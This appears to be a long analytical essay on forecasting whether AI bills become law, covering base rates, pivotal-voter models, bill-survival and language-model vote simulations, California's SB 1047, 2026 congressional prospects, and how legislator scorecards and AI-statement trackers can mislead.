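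But senators from the same party often don't decide independently. If all 15 follow a leader who has a 60% chance of backing the bill, it has a 60% chance of passing instead of 40%, although no individual senator's probability has changed. Party strategy probably mattered in this way in September 2026, when 43 of 47 Senate Democrats blocked a bill on data centre costs that nearly all House Democrats had supported.

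### How often AI bills become law

A forecast of enactment usually starts from a *base rate*, the share of similar bills that became law. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) counts 68,863 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 were enacted. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports 558 bills with titles about AI in official records from 2015 onward, of which 14 had become law. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports roughly 100 new state laws from more than 1,000 bills in 2025. The older state figures below come from the study of AI votes by Parinandi and colleagues.

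| Bills | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All bills in Congress, 2001–15 | 2,513 of 68,863 | 3.6% |
| Federal bills with AI titles, since 2015 | 14 of 558 | 2.5% |
| State AI bills, 2018–22 | 27 of 181 | 15% |
| State AI bills, 2025 | roughly 100 of over 1,000 | about 10% |
| Texas bills on child safety and biometrics, 2025 | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The two lists define an AI bill differently, and the choice of definition can change the number of bills counted severalfold. The fall in the states' passage rate from 15% to about 10% therefore doesn't show that AI bills have become harder to pass.

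The passage rate depends just as much on other counting rules. Sponsors often introduce the same text in both chambers, and at most one copy normally becomes law. If ten proposals each have two copies and two of the proposals pass, the rate is 10% per bill but 20% per proposal. If a third proposal becomes law as part of a larger package, the rate per proposal is 30%, although the third proposal's own bills still count as failures. A bill can also become law after its original text has been replaced. Nay gives the example of a short bill on housing taxes for service members, which had become the 906-page Affordable Care Act by the time it passed. Some of the 558 federal bills were still pending when Le and colleagues counted them, so a few could still become law.

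Enactment rates also differ widely between states. Across the five most common AI topics in 2025, Texas considered 41 bills and enacted more than a quarter of them, according to Jamison and Palacios Figueroa. New York considered 76 and enacted few. The national rate of 10% is therefore probably too high an estimate for a New York bill. It is probably also too high for a bill that puts heavy duties on AI developers, since many of the bills in these counts deal with easier subjects, such as how state agencies use AI.

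### Gatekeepers and pivotal voters

Most failed bills never reach a floor vote. *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) includes data on 172,000 federal bills, of which 23,000 (13%) reached the floor. If about 4% become law, roughly nine in ten failed bills never reach the floor.

Leaders sometimes keep a bill off the floor even though it would pass. For example, in a House with 220 majority members and 215 minority members, an AI bill supported by the whole minority and 40 majority members would pass by 255 to 180. But the 180 opponents are most of the Speaker's party, so the Speaker has good reason not to hold the vote. A model based on ideal points could predict the count perfectly and still not help predict whether the bill becomes law. Supporters can force a vote if 218 members sign a *discharge petition*, but majority members who sign one are openly defying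 their leaders.

Leaders mostly call votes they expect to win, so the high success rate of bills that reach a floor vote is a poor guide to how much support the other bills have.

A bill that gets past the gatekeepers still has to win over the pivots. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel developed the best-known version of this account in the 1990s. For a bill that makes AI rules stricter, the pivot for cloture is the 41st senator, counting from the one who wants the least regulation. If the President vetoes the bill, an override takes 67 votes in the Senate, and the pivot moves to the 34th senator. In the House, an override takes 290 votes when all members vote, so the pivot is the 146th member.

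On the scale from earlier sections, where 0 means no rules, put the status quo at 0.2, the 41st senator at 0.35 and the 34th at 0.25. The 41st senator prefers a stricter bill to the status quo as long as the bill is below

2 × 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.5

If the President will sign, the Senate can pass anything up to 0.5. If the President would veto any stricter rule, the limit is 2 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.3. An election that moves the median senator from 0.5 to 0.7 but leaves the 34th senator in place doesn't raise the 0.3 limit.

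The account is useful for ruling out bills, but it requires very precise estimates of ideal points. If the 34th senator's true position is 0.2, only 0.05 below the estimate, no stricter bill can survive a veto. We cannot locate the pivots anywhere near that precisely from the few AI votes on record.

### Models of bill survival

Another approach is to look for features that successful bills share, without measuring members' positions. *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) predicted which bills would get out of committee. Adding the bill's contents to a baseline model that used facts about the sponsor and the committee significantly reduced errors. According to *Congress's Magic Words* (2012), an account of the work on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, the sponsor's identity added surprisingly little once the model included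 the bill's words. Bills containing words associated with spending, such as "authorize", were more likely to survive.

Nay tried to predict enactment, which is much rarer. A model that predicts every bill will fail is right 96% of the time on his data, so accuracy is almost useless as a measure. He used the *Brier score* instead. The score for each bill is the square of the difference between the predicted probability of enactment and the outcome, which is 1 if the bill becomes law and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the bill fails and 0.64 if it becomes law. The forecaster's score is the average over all bills, and lower is better.

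Nay trained each model only on earlier Congresses and tested it on the next one, as a real forecaster would have to. He compared the bills' text and their context as predictors. The context included the sponsor's party, seniority and committee posts, the number of cosponsors and the month of introduction.

| Information used | Brier score at introduction | Brier score with the latest version of the bill |
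|---|---|---|
| Past enactment rate in the chamber | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

At introduction, the best model improved on the base rate's Brier score by about 17%. It also ranked bills fairly well, giving a bill that became law a higher probability than one that failed about 85% of the time. A model using only the bill text didn't improve on the base rate's Brier score.

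Part of the 40% improvement with the latest version may come from the model learning which bills had already advanced, rather than from what the text would do. For 87% of bills, the text never changed after introduction because they got no further, so a new version is a sign that a bill has advanced.

Eidelman and colleagues at FiscalNote, a company that tracks legislation, applied similar methods to more than a million state bills. They predicted whether a bill would reach the floor, which happened to 41% of bills in the average state. The share ranged from under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts to 75% in Colorado and Arkansas. Guessing the more common outcome in each state gave 32 errors per 100 bills. A model with only the title and a short description made 27, one with only the sponsors made 24, and one with committee assignments and other basic facts about the bill made 19. A model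 with all of this information made 14. Adding events after introduction, such as amendments and committee votes, reduced errors to six.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would do on future bills. The researchers held out a tenth of the bills at a time and trained on the rest, so a model could learn from bills in the same session as the ones it was predicting, which was not possible in Nay's test.

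The most useful predictors also differed between states. Sponsorship by a member of the majority party was the most important sponsor feature in Wisconsin but ranked near the bottom in Texas. Bipartisan sponsorship ranked among the top five predictors in Missouri and Virginia but outside the top 200 in Minnesota and Pennsylvania. A model of AI bills that pooled all the states could easily overestimate how much having a majority-party sponsor helps a bill in Texas.

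Neither Nay nor Eidelman and colleagues used ideal points as predictors. Adding them might help, especially if leaders avoid bills that divide their party. But much of the models' accuracy already comes from committee posts and procedural events, which are easier to observe than a member's position on AI.

Failures are easier to predict than successes. *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (2020) reports an F1 score of 0.86 for bills that failed and only 0.41 for bills that became law. Overall accuracy would mostly reflect the failures, but companies and campaigners usually want to know which few bills will pass.

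### Language models that simulate votes

Researchers have recently asked large language models to role-play as legislators. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, did this for 710 members and 47 important votes from 2024. They gave a model each member's name, age, country, national party and political group, along with speeches from the debate, and asked how that member would vote.

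The best model had an F1 score of 0.793, weighted by how common each of the three possible votes was. Always guessing yes, the most common vote, scored 0.666. The model also identified a political group's majority position 86% of the time. But it predicted too many yes votes and almost no abstentions. That would have been a serious weakness in June 2026, when 27% of the members who took part in the vote on changes to the EU's AI Act abstained.

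The model seems to have relied mainly on who the members were. When the researchers replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. Removing individual facts showed that national party was the strongest predictor. Such a simulation may therefore add little to a forecast that already uses the party's position. It also needs speeches that members give shortly before the vote.

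*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares language models with two party-based rules, also in the European Parliament. The first rule predicts that members will vote the way their group most often voted in the past, and it was right 65% of the time. The second predicts that members will vote with the majority of their group on the vote in question, and it was more accurate than the language models. The second rule requires the result, so nobody could use it in advance, but a forecaster who knows how a group has told its members to vote could come close.

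For the US Congress, *Political Actor Agent* (2024) also uses language models to predict roll calls. Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026), in *PoliticalSim*, object that it leaves out committees, amendments and negotiations with interest groups. Their own simulation includes all three. In it, a committee chair can drop a bill, pass it on as written, or make it larger or smaller. Legislators from districts give a weight of 0.7 to their district's interests and 0.3 to their party's position, and dislike large changes. If a bill helps a legislator's district by one unit and her party opposes it, her payoff from a bill of size s is

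0.7s − 0.3s − 0.5s²

At full size (s = 1) this is −0.1, so she opposes the bill, but at half size it is 0.075, so she supports it. The simulation can therefore represent a compromise that saves a bill, which a model of isolated votes can't. But the weights are assumptions, and the 100 bills are fictional, so the forecasts can't be checked against real outcomes.

Le and colleagues tested how well language models predict the fate of 99 real AI bills, of which 38 had passed and 61 had failed. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a method's accuracy on passed bills and its accuracy on failed bills. Language models that read the bill's text scored 0.80, below the 0.86 scored by a rule that looked only at whether the bill was in the US Congress. Adding a record of earlier events raised the models' score to 0.89. All of that gain came from the 36% of bills that had such a record.

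Even the 0.89 may be too high, because some of the recorded events came from analyses that experts published after the bill's date, and the models could sometimes reproduce facts from after the decision they were predicting. Another version scored 0.96, but 64% of the bills had been decided before its models' training ended.

The main models in the European study and in Le and colleagues' work date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so these scores are not an upper limit for language models. Newer models' training data also covers more past bills, so a fair test would have them forecast pending bills and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

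### Multiplying the stages

To forecast enactment, one can estimate the chance that a bill clears each stage, given that it cleared the stages before. Suppose an AI bill has a 10% chance of getting a floor vote, an 80% chance of passing if it does, a 50% chance of then passing the other chamber, and a 90% chance of then getting the President's signature. Ignoring the small chance of an override, the chance that it becomes law is

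0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.036

or 3.6%, which happens to match the rate for all federal bills in Nay's data. The table shows what happens if one of the stages becomes certain.

| Stage that becomes certain | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| Presidential signature | 4.0% |
| Passage in the first chamber, if it votes | 4.5% |
| Passage in the other chamber | 7.2% |
| Floor vote in the first chamber | 36% |

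An analyst with perfect ideal points could predict whether the bill would win its first floor vote if it got one. She would raise her forecast of enactment from 3.6% to 4.5% if the bill would win, and lower it to zero if it would lose. Over many such bills, her expected Brier score would improve only from 0.0347 to 0.0344. If she instead knew only which bills would get a floor vote, her score would improve to 0.0230.

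Treating the stages separately understates the value of vote estimates, because leaders count votes before they schedule a bill. Evidence that a bill would lose, or would split the majority party, should therefore also lower the 10% chance of reaching the floor. But two bills with equal support can have very different chances of reaching the floor if the committee chair opposes one of them.

Each percentage must also be conditional on the bill having passed the earlier stages. A forecaster might think the President is 70% likely to oppose a bill as it stands today. But if leaders from the President's own party pass it anyway, they have probably reached an agreement with the White House first, so using a 30% chance of signature would make the forecast much too low.

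### California's SB 1047

The legislature's votes on California's SB 1047 were a poor guide to the bill's outcome. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The state Senate passed it by 32 to 1 in May. In August, an Assembly committee removed a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the state's power to sue developers before any harm occurred. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

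The number of no votes in the Senate rose from one to nine after amendments weakened the bill, which is hard to explain with the spatial model. The amendments should have moved the bill's cutpoint toward the lax end and won over some opponents. AI companies and several Democratic members of Congress had campaigned against the bill over the summer, so the political risk of voting yes may have changed more than the policy did.

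A forecaster who followed only the legislature would have been confident by the end of August 2024 that California's SB 1047 would become law. Governor Newsom vetoed roughly one in six of the bills that reached him that year, which suggests an 83% chance of signature. Because he vetoed SB 1047, that forecast would have a Brier score of 0.69. In mid-September Newsom said he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", and lowering the forecast to 40% at that point would have reduced the score to 0.16. An override was also unlikely, since it required 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly, where the bill had won only 48, and the legislature had not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

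Signatures and vetoes can help place a governor on a scale, as votes do for legislators. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that mainly requires large AI developers to be open about their safety practices. If no state law is at 0, SB 53 at 0.3 and SB 1047 at 0.6, his veto of SB 1047 puts him below 0.3 and his signing of SB 53 puts him above 0.15. This assumes that his views stayed the same and that both bills fit on one scale. His veto message makes the second assumption doubtful, because he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings.

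A forecast on SB 1047 also depended on whether the question was about that bill or about any California safety law for frontier AI developers. The bill did not become law, but California passed such a law by the end of 2025.

Prediction markets and forecasting sites run questions on individual bills, and their forecasts can be compared with those of statistical models using the Brier score. The comparison is fair only if both forecast the same bills on the same dates. A market price from the week before a veto reflects the governor's public remarks, which aren't available to a model run when the bill is introduced. The comparison also needs many bills. If each of 12 AI bills has a 3.6% chance of becoming law, there is a 64% chance that all of them fail, and a forecaster who always answers "0%" would then have a perfect score. The bill-survival studies compare their models with base rates,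 so they don't show whether the models would predict better than a well-informed lobbyist.

### Congress in 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill that would regulate the most powerful AI models and block some state laws for three years. Three Democrats and three Republicans, including Obernolte and Trahan, backed the release. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the bill the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

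The draft had bipartisan support, which a forecaster could have read as a good sign, but preemption made that support harder to keep. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because it would override state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Dropping preemption might have satisfied these groups, but the bill would probably have lost support among members who mainly wanted a single national standard.

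The prospects for AI legislation seemed to improve in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks from AI. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI testing bill, S. 2938. Obernolte and Trahan were promoting their bill, by then called the Frontier Act.

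The main obstacles remained. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess ending after the election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do. By 28 September, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, and Senate Democrats then blocked it.

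In mid-September, a forecaster might have given the Hawley-Blumenthal bill a 10% chance of reaching a Senate vote by the end of the Congress, a 50% chance of passing that vote, a 20% chance of then passing the House, and a 30% chance of then being signed. Multiplied together, these guesses give the bill a 0.3% chance of becoming law. If the publicity doubled the chance of a Senate vote, the result would be only 0.6%. The 30% may be too low, since a Republican House would be unlikely to pass the bill against the President's wishes, but raising it to 90% would bring the original estimate only to 0.9%. News about momentum in one chamber should therefore have changed the forecast by less than a percentage point.

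Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, report that Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January 2027 after the midterm elections, and suggest that this could bring a federal AI standard. Bills not enacted by the end of the current Congress will die, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic leaders and committee chairs will then decide which ones get a vote.

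Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can still veto them. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto leaves room mainly for light regulation. The pivotal-voter account supports this, at least for a bill that has to pass on its own. If Trump opposes a bill, its supporters need 67 senators and about 290 House members to override a veto, which means winning over many Republicans. AI provisions could still become law as part of a budget or defence package that the President wants to sign.

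These changes might offset each other. For example, a strict AI bill in 2027 might have a 40% chance of getting a floor vote, a 60% chance of passing that vote, a 70% chance of passing the other chamber, and a 20% chance of then being signed by the President or enacted over a veto. Its chance of becoming law would be 3.4%, slightly lower than that of the bill in the earlier example, even though it is four times as likely to get a floor vote.

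The new Congress may therefore hold more roll calls on AI without many more bills becoming law. That would give analysts more data on members' positions, but votes on bills that everyone expects the President to veto need careful interpretation. Members may cast them for show, as some may have done in the 99–1 vote on the moratorium.

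## How scorecards and trackers misread the record

Campaigners, journalists and voters are more likely to consult a *scorecard* or a *tracker* than to estimate ideal points. In a scorecard, a group rates legislators by how often they took its side. A tracker is a database that sorts or grades legislators by their public statements. Either can misrepresent a legislator's position even if every vote and quotation in it is accurate.

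### How a percentage can exaggerate extremism

A group typically picks ten to 30 votes on issues it considers important and decides which way it wanted members to vote on each. As Poole (1981) explains, a member's rating is then

100 × correct votes / (correct votes + incorrect votes)

Unlike an item-response model, the formula ignores each vote's cutpoint. Suppose a group that wants strict AI rules scores ten votes and counts yes as the correct answer on all of them. If the cutpoints are at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a legislator with an ideal point of 0.4 votes yes on the four lowest and scores 40%. If the group instead scores ten close votes, with five cutpoints just below 0.5 and five just above, the same legislator votes no every time and scores 0%.

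| Ideal point | Score on evenly spread votes | Score on close votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% |

With the close votes, the legislators at 0.4 and 0.6 look like opposites, and the one at 0.6 looks the same as the one at 0.9. Some randomness in voting would soften the effect, but with a discrimination of 10 and every cutpoint at 0.5, the legislators at 0.4 and 0.6 would still have expected scores of 27% and 73%, much further apart than their actual positions.

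According to Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues (1999) in *The R2 = .93*, James Snyder argued in a 1992 article that interest groups tend to leave out lopsided votes, and that their ratings therefore exaggerate how extreme legislators are. He called this *artificial extremism*.

*Pick Your Poison* (Kisaalita, 2020) describes how the American Conservative Union (ACU), which rates how conservative members of Congress are, scored the Senate's votes on Neil Gorsuch. In April 2017, the Senate held four votes on the way to confirming him to the Supreme Court. Three Democrats, Joe Manchin, Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly, sided with the Republicans on three of the votes, but the ACU scored only the other one, a party-line vote to change the Senate's rules. For the whole year, it gave Heitkamp and Donnelly 0% and Manchin 8%, the highest score of any Democrat. The lowest-scoring Republican, Susan Collins,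 got 48%.

NOMINATE also ranked Manchin as the most conservative Democrat and Collins as the most liberal Republican, but placed them only 0.053 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. Manchin was 0.707 from the most liberal Democrat. The ACU's ratings therefore stretched a very small gap between the parties to 40 points and compressed the much larger range among Democrats to eight points.

Kisaalita's broader test, which covered the House from 1980 to 2017, contradicted Snyder. For each year, she divided the scale into 20 equal parts and took the vote with the highest discrimination in each. She applied an item-response model to this comparison set and to the votes scored by the ACU and its liberal counterpart, Americans for Democratic Action (ADA). The average Democrat and the average Republican were 2.07 units apart on the comparison set but only 1.83 apart on either group's votes.

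This doesn't refute Snyder's argument about percentages, because Kisaalita compared item-response estimates, which account for cutpoints, rather than the groups' published ratings. Her comparison set may also exaggerate the distance between the parties, because the votes with the highest discrimination are often party-line votes. Still, her result is a good reason not to assume that every group's choice of votes makes Congress look more polarised.

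### What a score of zero means

Groups often care most about differences among their allies. If the group that wants strict AI rules based its scorecard on five votes with cutpoints from 0.55 to 0.95, a legislator at 0.6 would score 20% and one at 0.9 would score 80%. Every legislator below 0.55 would score 0%, including one at 0.5 who wants a good deal of regulation.

Brunell and colleagues found this pattern in ADA and ACU ratings from 1971 to 1996, though more clearly for the ADA. House Republicans' ADA scores averaged 16.7 with a standard deviation of 18.7, while Democrats' averaged 63.8 with a standard deviation of 28.1. The ACU gave House members a score of 0 1,031 times, but the ADA gave the same member a perfect liberal score in only 18.5% of those cases. The two groups' House ratings still had a correlation of −0.92, so a very strong correlation can hide large disagreements about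 individual members.

A score of 0% from an AI safety group would not show that a member opposes all AI rules. An industry group's scorecard would probably use different votes, so it might separate members to whom the safety group gave the same score.

Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Suppose a legislator at 0.6 faces five votes with cutpoints of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 in one year, and scores 80%. The next year's cutpoints are 0.3, 0.5, 0.65, 0.7 and 0.8, and she scores 40% though her position hasn't changed. House and Senate scores differ for the same reason. *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers* (Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder, 1999) derives an index to correct for these shifts. *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings* (Herron, 2000) proposes an adjustment that brought ratings closer to legislators' true preferences in simulations. Readers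 with only the published percentage can't make either correction.

### Absences and signatures

Some groups count an absence as an incorrect vote. If a member attends six of ten scored votes and takes the group's side on all six, she scores 60% under this rule and 100% if the group leaves absences out. The 100% is a better guess at her position, since the 60% makes her look like a partial opponent, but it doesn't show that it is based on only six votes.

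Ratings can be unreliable for legislators who miss many votes. In 2004, when John Kerry was about to become the Democratic candidate for president, the political magazine *National Journal* named him the most liberal senator of 2003 on the basis of 62 votes. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *"The Most Liberal Senator"?*, point out that he had missed 60% of those votes while campaigning, compared with 2.9% for the average senator. They re-estimated the scores with margins of error and found only a 30% chance that Kerry was the most liberal, and they could not rule out that he was 20th.

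Other scorecards combine votes with cosponsorships. End Citizens United (2026), a group that campaigns on money in politics, grades members of Congress partly on whether they cosponsored a constitutional amendment, voted against a bill on voting rules and rejected money from corporate political action committees. The scorecard isn't about AI, but a group grading members on AI might well use the same method, since Congress has held so few votes on it.

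Not cosponsoring a bill is much weaker evidence of opposition than voting against it. Suppose a group's AI scorecard covers five votes and five bills to cosponsor. Senator A agrees with the group on everything. She votes its way all five times but cosponsors only one bill, because nobody asked her to sign the others. Senator B votes its way three times and cosponsors four bills. If all ten items count equally, A scores 60% and B scores 70%. If votes count double, A leads by 73% to 67%. Which senator looks more supportive depends on the group's weights, and neither weighting gives A the 100% that would reflect her views.

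Scoring signatures can also make them weaker evidence of members' views. A member who knows that a group will mark her down for not signing may sign a bill she has barely read.

### Scorecards that cover AI

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a rights group, scored 12 bills in the House and seven in the Senate for 2025, according to its *Congressional Scorecard Details Pro- and Anti-Civil Liberties Votes in Congress Since 2025* (2026). The only one on AI was the Senate amendment that struck the moratorium on state AI laws. The ACLU supported the amendment.

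Because the amendment passed by 99 to 1, this item barely affects the ranking of senators. If the seven items count equally, it adds about 14 points to every senator's score except Thom Tillis's. Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium, gets the same credit as Maria Cantwell, who fought it. A senator who opposed the ACLU on everything else would score 14% instead of 0%, which a reader could mistake for some commitment to civil liberties.

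A scorecard made up only of AI votes would have a different problem, because its scores could depend on which vote the group counts as correct. A group that wants more regulation would count a yes as correct on the Senate vote to strike the moratorium. On the Senate cloture vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, it could count a yes as correct because the bill addressed data centres' electricity costs, or a no because the bill was too weak. The table gives each party's average score on these two votes, ignoring changes in the Senate's membership between them and counting independents with the Democrats.

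| Correct vote on the data centre bill | Average Republican score | Average Democratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 99% | 54% |
| No | 49% | 96% |

Either choice is defensible, but each makes a different party look pro-regulation, so readers need to know which votes the group counted as correct and why.

OpenPolicy AI's *Our Scoring Formula* describes a scorecard that rates every US senator on alignment with five OECD principles for AI. It uses votes, bill sponsorships, committee actions and public statements, and links each score to its sources. But senators' AI votes have been so one-sided or partisan that most score differences within a party probably come from sponsorships and statements.

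The principles also cover a wide range of policies. The indicators for the first include workforce training and access to AI for rural areas and small businesses, while those for the fourth include testing requirements and incident reporting. A senator could score well on the first by supporting subsidies for AI and on the fourth by supporting restrictions on it. The separate scores might be informative, but an average of the five would not show how much regulation she wants.

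Even a scorecard on a narrow subject may mostly repeat the left-right scale. Kisaalita studied the ratings of the National Education Association, a teachers' union, for the four Congresses from 2007 to 2014. Legislators' positions on education votes had an average correlation of at least 0.95 with their general positions. If AI votes become as partisan as education votes, an AI scorecard will add little to what a reader could guess from a member's party.

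### Scores as a form of pressure

Groups could fairly reply that they don't publish scorecards to estimate ideal points. Clinton and colleagues note that groups often try to influence members by announcing in advance which votes they will score, and cite *CQ Weekly*'s description of scorecards as a lobbying tool. The ACLU is open about this aim, saying in its announcement that members who attack freedoms "should hear from those they represent" and reporting that it generated more than 56,000 constituent calls.

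A group that uses its scorecard to pressure legislators has good reason to choose close votes, since pressure is most useful where it might change the result. It also has reason to count absences as wrong if it needs members to turn up. But if the threat of a bad grade changes a member's vote, the scorecard reports the changed vote. A member who votes for an AI bill for this reason may vote differently once the group stops watching.

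Scorecards also help only those voters who understand them. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, question whether voters interpret ratings correctly, especially ratings from groups they disagree with. A voter who favours redistribution has to know that Americans for Prosperity is a conservative group before she can count a 100% rating from it against her representative. AI groups are newer, and their names reveal little about their positions. A voter could easily assume that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against blocking state AI laws, represents the industry.

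### Three trackers of statements

Trackers use what legislators say, so they can include members who have never cast a relevant vote. Three trackers from 2026 tried to cover all of Congress.

#### Positive, critical or mixed

In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, published a survey of members' views on AI based on their public statements and the bills they had proposed. Mathur found enough material to sort 256 members as generally positive toward AI, generally critical or mixed. (The published totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.) Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the other party's usual view.

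Mathur also asked members by email whether they agreed with their category. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Several Democratic offices objected to the word "critical", and Mathur moved about a dozen members out of that category. Representative Dave Min, for instance, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't address AI's effects. After Mathur's email, he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", and Mathur moved him to "mixed".

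Nearly 60% of 134 Democrats is about 80 people. Adding back the dozen affected by these changes gives 92, or 69%, about the same as the share of Republicans who were positive. Much of the difference in party unity on AI in the published figures therefore comes from how Democrats' press offices wanted to describe them. Mathur thought the objections showed that some Democrats were uncomfortable looking anti-AI, which seems right, but a member's choice of label doesn't show how she would vote.

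The percentages also leave out everyone Mathur couldn't sort. Nearly 70% of 118 Republicans is about 82, or roughly 30% of all Republicans in Congress. The true share could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the unsorted Republicans were positive, to close to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but members who speak about AI may well have stronger views on it than members who don't.

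A member's opinion of AI can differ from their opinion on regulating it. Mathur cited Senator Mike Lee's article in favour of easier permits for AI infrastructure as an example of a positive view, but a member could agree with Lee about permits and still want strict safety tests. Every Republican Mathur interviewed wanted at least some regulation, and all but one of the Republican senators had voted to strike the moratorium. The database is good evidence that the parties talk about AI differently, but weaker evidence about which bills their members would support.

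#### Scores from language models

Zephaniah Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, relied mostly on language models. In January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then gave each member three scores from 0 to 100, for how seriously they took *artificial general intelligence* (AGI, usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks), how worried they were about a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. Running the code cost roughly $300.

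Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members, and Roe left them out of the charts. Roe judged that about 20 of the rest took AGI seriously, with no obvious party split. The post names 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. But Roe describes seven of the 21 as mainly worried about losing a race with China, and six of those seven are Republicans. A campaigner who treated all 21 as allies on safety would include members who might oppose safety rules because the rules could slow American companies down.

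Roe acknowledges that the scores are noisy. GPT-4o assigns a probability to each possible score, and Roe's code averages them. If the model gives 90 and 30 equal probability, the member gets 60. A member whose statements are clearly moderate could also get 60, so the same score can reflect either a moderate view or the model's uncertainty between two very different views.

Roe also thought members at both political extremes might be more worried about existential risk than moderates. A reader pointed out that this could be an illusion, since Congress has few moderates. Suppose there are 200 members on the left, 200 on the right and 40 in the middle, and 10% of each group is very worried. A chart would show 20 worried members on each side and only four in the middle, even though moderates are just as likely to be worried. Roe agreed this was possible but suspected the pattern was real.

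#### Grades on existential risk

In November 2026, after the midterm elections, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram 2026) introduced a tracker that grades members on how seriously they take catastrophic risk from AI. By Amram's count, 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress have an A or a B. The site also tracks positions on four topics related to safety, which should predict votes better than a general grade.

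Claude assigned the first grades. Amram then checked those of almost every senator and made a few changes, but could not check the House as thoroughly. Even a fairly accurate grader can inflate a count like this. Suppose 85 of 435 House members deserve an A or a B, and the model identifies 90% of them but also gives an A or a B to 10% of the other 350. The tracker would list about 77 members correctly and 35 wrongly, for a total of 112. Nearly a third of the list would be wrong, even though the model had graded 90% of the House correctly.

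The rise from Roe's 20 members to Amram's 162 ten months later also doesn't show that concern grew eightfold, because Roe counted members who took AGI seriously, while Amram graded statements about catastrophic risk, and the two used different models and standards. Concern probably did grow. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported on 10 September 2026 that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly, had drawn statements from lawmakers who don't often engage forcefully in debates about AI. But a statement made during a week of heavy news coverage may not reflect a lasting priority.

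### Silence read as opposition

A tracker's blank entries depend partly on how thoroughly someone searched. Roe's search left 151 members without substantial quotations in January. Mathur could not categorise about 280 in June, although AI had received more attention by then. Mathur needed enough evidence to choose a category, which is a higher standard than finding a quotation. A member could therefore have a blank entry in one tracker but not the other without having changed her behaviour.

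Suppose an analyst thinks a senator has a 40% chance of supporting a safety bill, and that 60% of supporters and 20% of opponents make a strong public statement about AI risk. The chance of support rises to 67% if a tracker finds such a statement and falls to 25% if she has made none. But if the tracker misses half of all such statements, finding none lowers the chance only to 34%.

A statement is equally informative in both cases, but silence becomes much less informative. Grading a silent member as an opponent is therefore a mistake, particularly in the House, where many members get little national press coverage. Roe left silent members out of the charts, which was better than giving them zeros, as long as readers remember that the charts don't represent all of Congress.

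### Concern read as support for a bill

A reader of Roe's post who had recently started working in policy warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Any bill has flaws that can justify a no vote. The member may be sincerely worried about AI and still think a particular bill is badly written, costs too much or gives power to the wrong agency.

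Legislators who share a concern about AI can also cast opposite votes. For example, two senators who both get an A for warning about catastrophic risk might vote differently on the FRONTIER Act because they disagree about preemption.

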